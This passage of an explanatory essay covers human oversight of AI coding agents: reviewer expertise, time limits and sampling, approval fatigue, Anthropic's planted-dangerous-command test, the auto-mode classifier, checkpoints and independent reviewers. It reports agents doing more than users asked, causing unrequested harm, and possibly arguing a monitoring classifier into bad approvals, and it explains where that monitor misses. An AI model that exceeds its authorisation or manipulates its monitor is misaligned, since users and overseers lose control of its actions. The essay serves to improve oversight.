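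Averaging a weak human judgement with the AI's can make a numerical estimate worse. If the AI's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the person's have one of 20, a simple average of the two has a standard deviation of 10.3, about twice the AI's own. The best weighted average gives the person's estimate a weight of only 6% and reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 4.9.

Anthropic found that people who know little about a task also get less from an agent. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures may be unreliable because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript,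 and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude. A session that went well could make its user look more expert.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so an overseer may need only a working knowledge of the field. If she lacks even that, an organisation can split the task into parts, some of which she can judge. She may not know whether a statistical model is right for the farming data, but she can say whether a farm that grew nothing that year belongs in it. For the other parts, the form should let her record "I don't know" before she sees the AI's answer, and send the question to someone else. In the preprint co-authored by Capraro, seeing a wrong suggestion first almost eliminated "I don't know" replies.

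### Forty decisions in an hour

Even a capable overseer runs out of time. If an agent makes 40 decisions in an hour and the overseer thinks about each one independently for five minutes, she needs 200 minutes to review that hour of work. The agent either waits for her and loses most of its speed, or carries on and builds later decisions on ones she hasn't yet judged.

She could judge four decisions chosen at random, which would take 20 minutes. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, the 40 include 4 errors, and her sample contains 0.4 of them on average and none about 64% of the time. Even if she recognises every error she looks at, she misses an average of nine in ten errors across the 40 decisions.

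The sample is more useful for estimating quality over time. After 50 such sessions, she has judged 200 decisions and found about 20 errors, which puts the agent's error rate between roughly 7% and 15%. The range would be somewhat wider if errors cluster in the same sessions. This estimate could help her organisation decide whether to keep using the agent for this kind of work, but it wouldn't correct the errors outside the sample.

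The 10% error rate is only an assumption, and real rates depend on what counts as an error. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 test runs, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did more than the user had asked in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*. A run can involve many decisions, so the rate of this error per decision could be much lower. A random sample of four would then be even less likely to contain one.

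Forty steps is realistic for one session. Anthropic reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and that each prompt leads to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Many of the actions are minor, such as opening a file. But reading all the output from four turns at 240 words a minute would take 40 minutes, not counting the time needed to judge it.

### How people supervise coding agents

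With so much to review, people approve almost everything or stop reviewing individual steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that many users had already changed their settings to weaken or bypass the requests.

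The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can be a reasonable use of time, but it depends on the user noticing problems without being prompted.

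A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only 1 request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a request that reviewers should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command during coding tasks, using 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, ITmedia reports, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions instead of the person, blocked it in 937 (89%).

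People caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fading attention could explain the drop, but people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so they may make up more of the late figures. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a special environment, and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic was testing its own product and has an interest in showing that the product can work without manual approvals.

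The company also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Attention may also fade over a longer period. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time than people whose AI helped them deliberate. The first group then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. An organisation that tests its overseers only in their first week could therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch later.

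Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People have fewer tiring requests to answer, but they also have fewer occasions to form a view.

### Choosing which decisions to judge

If an overseer has 20 minutes, enough to judge only four of 40 decisions independently, she should choose the four where an error would do the most harm. Suppose all 40 are equally likely to be wrong, but an error in any of four decisions would do 20 times as much harm as an error in any of the other 36. Judging those four would cover 69% of the expected harm (80 of 116 units), while judging four chosen at random would cover 10% on average.

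The overseer has to choose which kinds of decision the agent should stop at before work starts, because the agent may not recognise an important one when it gets there. For a data analysis, they might be which outcome to measure and which cases to include. For a coding task, they might be any action that deletes data or sends it outside the organisation. At each one, the agent stops without naming the option it prefers, and the overseer records her view before it continues.

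Telling an agent to ask first can greatly reduce how often it goes beyond the request. In the study that Playtech describes, Claude Code never did so in the comparison runs where its instructions included a sentence about getting the user's consent. Without that sentence, it did so in 17.1% of runs. But if an agent stops to ask too often, people will go back to approving requests without reading them, so the list of actions that need approval has to stay short.

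Checkpoints work best for decisions that the overseer can recognise in advance and knows enough to judge. They would have covered all four choices in the farming study, but they would miss a problem that arises from an unexpected combination of small steps. The analysts' switch rate also suggests that many people would abandon their recorded view once the agent replied, so the checkpoint needs a second person who can see the original disagreement.

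### A reviewer who has not seen the exchange

A second reviewer who stays out of the conversation hasn't heard the AI's arguments and has no earlier agreement with it to defend. She receives the task, the raw materials and the finished product. For an analysis like the one in the farming study, she would choose a weighting and a method from the task alone before seeing her colleague's choices. If she then found a gain of 2% instead of 5%, the organisation would learn that the result depended on the method.

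The most detailed evidence on withholding the exchange comes from an AI reviewer, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

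The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. An uninvolved reviewer therefore needs to know the original request, even if she is better off without the agent's justification for its actions.

The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer who reads only the request and the result could make the same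 mistake, and might need to ask the user what she meant.

Having a tired person review what the classifier lets through would help very little. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier let 116 through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The same commands seem to have been hard for both to detect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes more sense as a slow check of a few actions than as an extra approval step for every action.

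The classifier also has a narrower task than most overseers, which is to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Neither test would have given grounds for stopping any of the agents in the farming study, because weighting farms one way or the other is neither dangerous nor forbidden.

### A fresh copy of the AI

A fresh copy is the same model in a new session, given the question and the raw materials but none of the conversation. Running one takes little effort and can show whether the conversation has changed the AI's answer. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment, Claude's prices averaged $64, with a standard deviation of about $5, when it was given no suggestion. If a manager's conversation with Claude ends at $100 and five fresh copies all answer between $58 and $70, the $100 probably came from the conversation. She should then check the conversation for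 a fact that justifies the higher price, because it may have contained a good reason as well as pressure.

The human's view can reach the fresh copy by accident. A request to "check that $100 is right" reveals it, and notes or comments that an agent has left in the project's files may reveal it too. The safest approach is to write the question before the exchange begins, then give the fresh copy that same wording and the original files.

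A fresh copy of the model is free of the conversation's influence but has the same preferences and blind spots. Using a different model helps to some extent. GPT-5.4 Mini's unprompted prices averaged about $7 less than Claude's, a difference that more copies of Claude would not have revealed. But Shi and colleagues found that different models also share many errors.

An overseer can also use fresh copies to decide where to spend her 20 minutes. Suppose one copy judges all 40 of the agent's decisions and disagrees with 6, including 2 of the 4 errors. If she examines four of those six, she will see 1.3 errors on average, compared with 0.4 in a random sample of four. The disagreements don't reveal the two errors that both copies made, so she still needs to spend part of her time on decisions where the copies agree.
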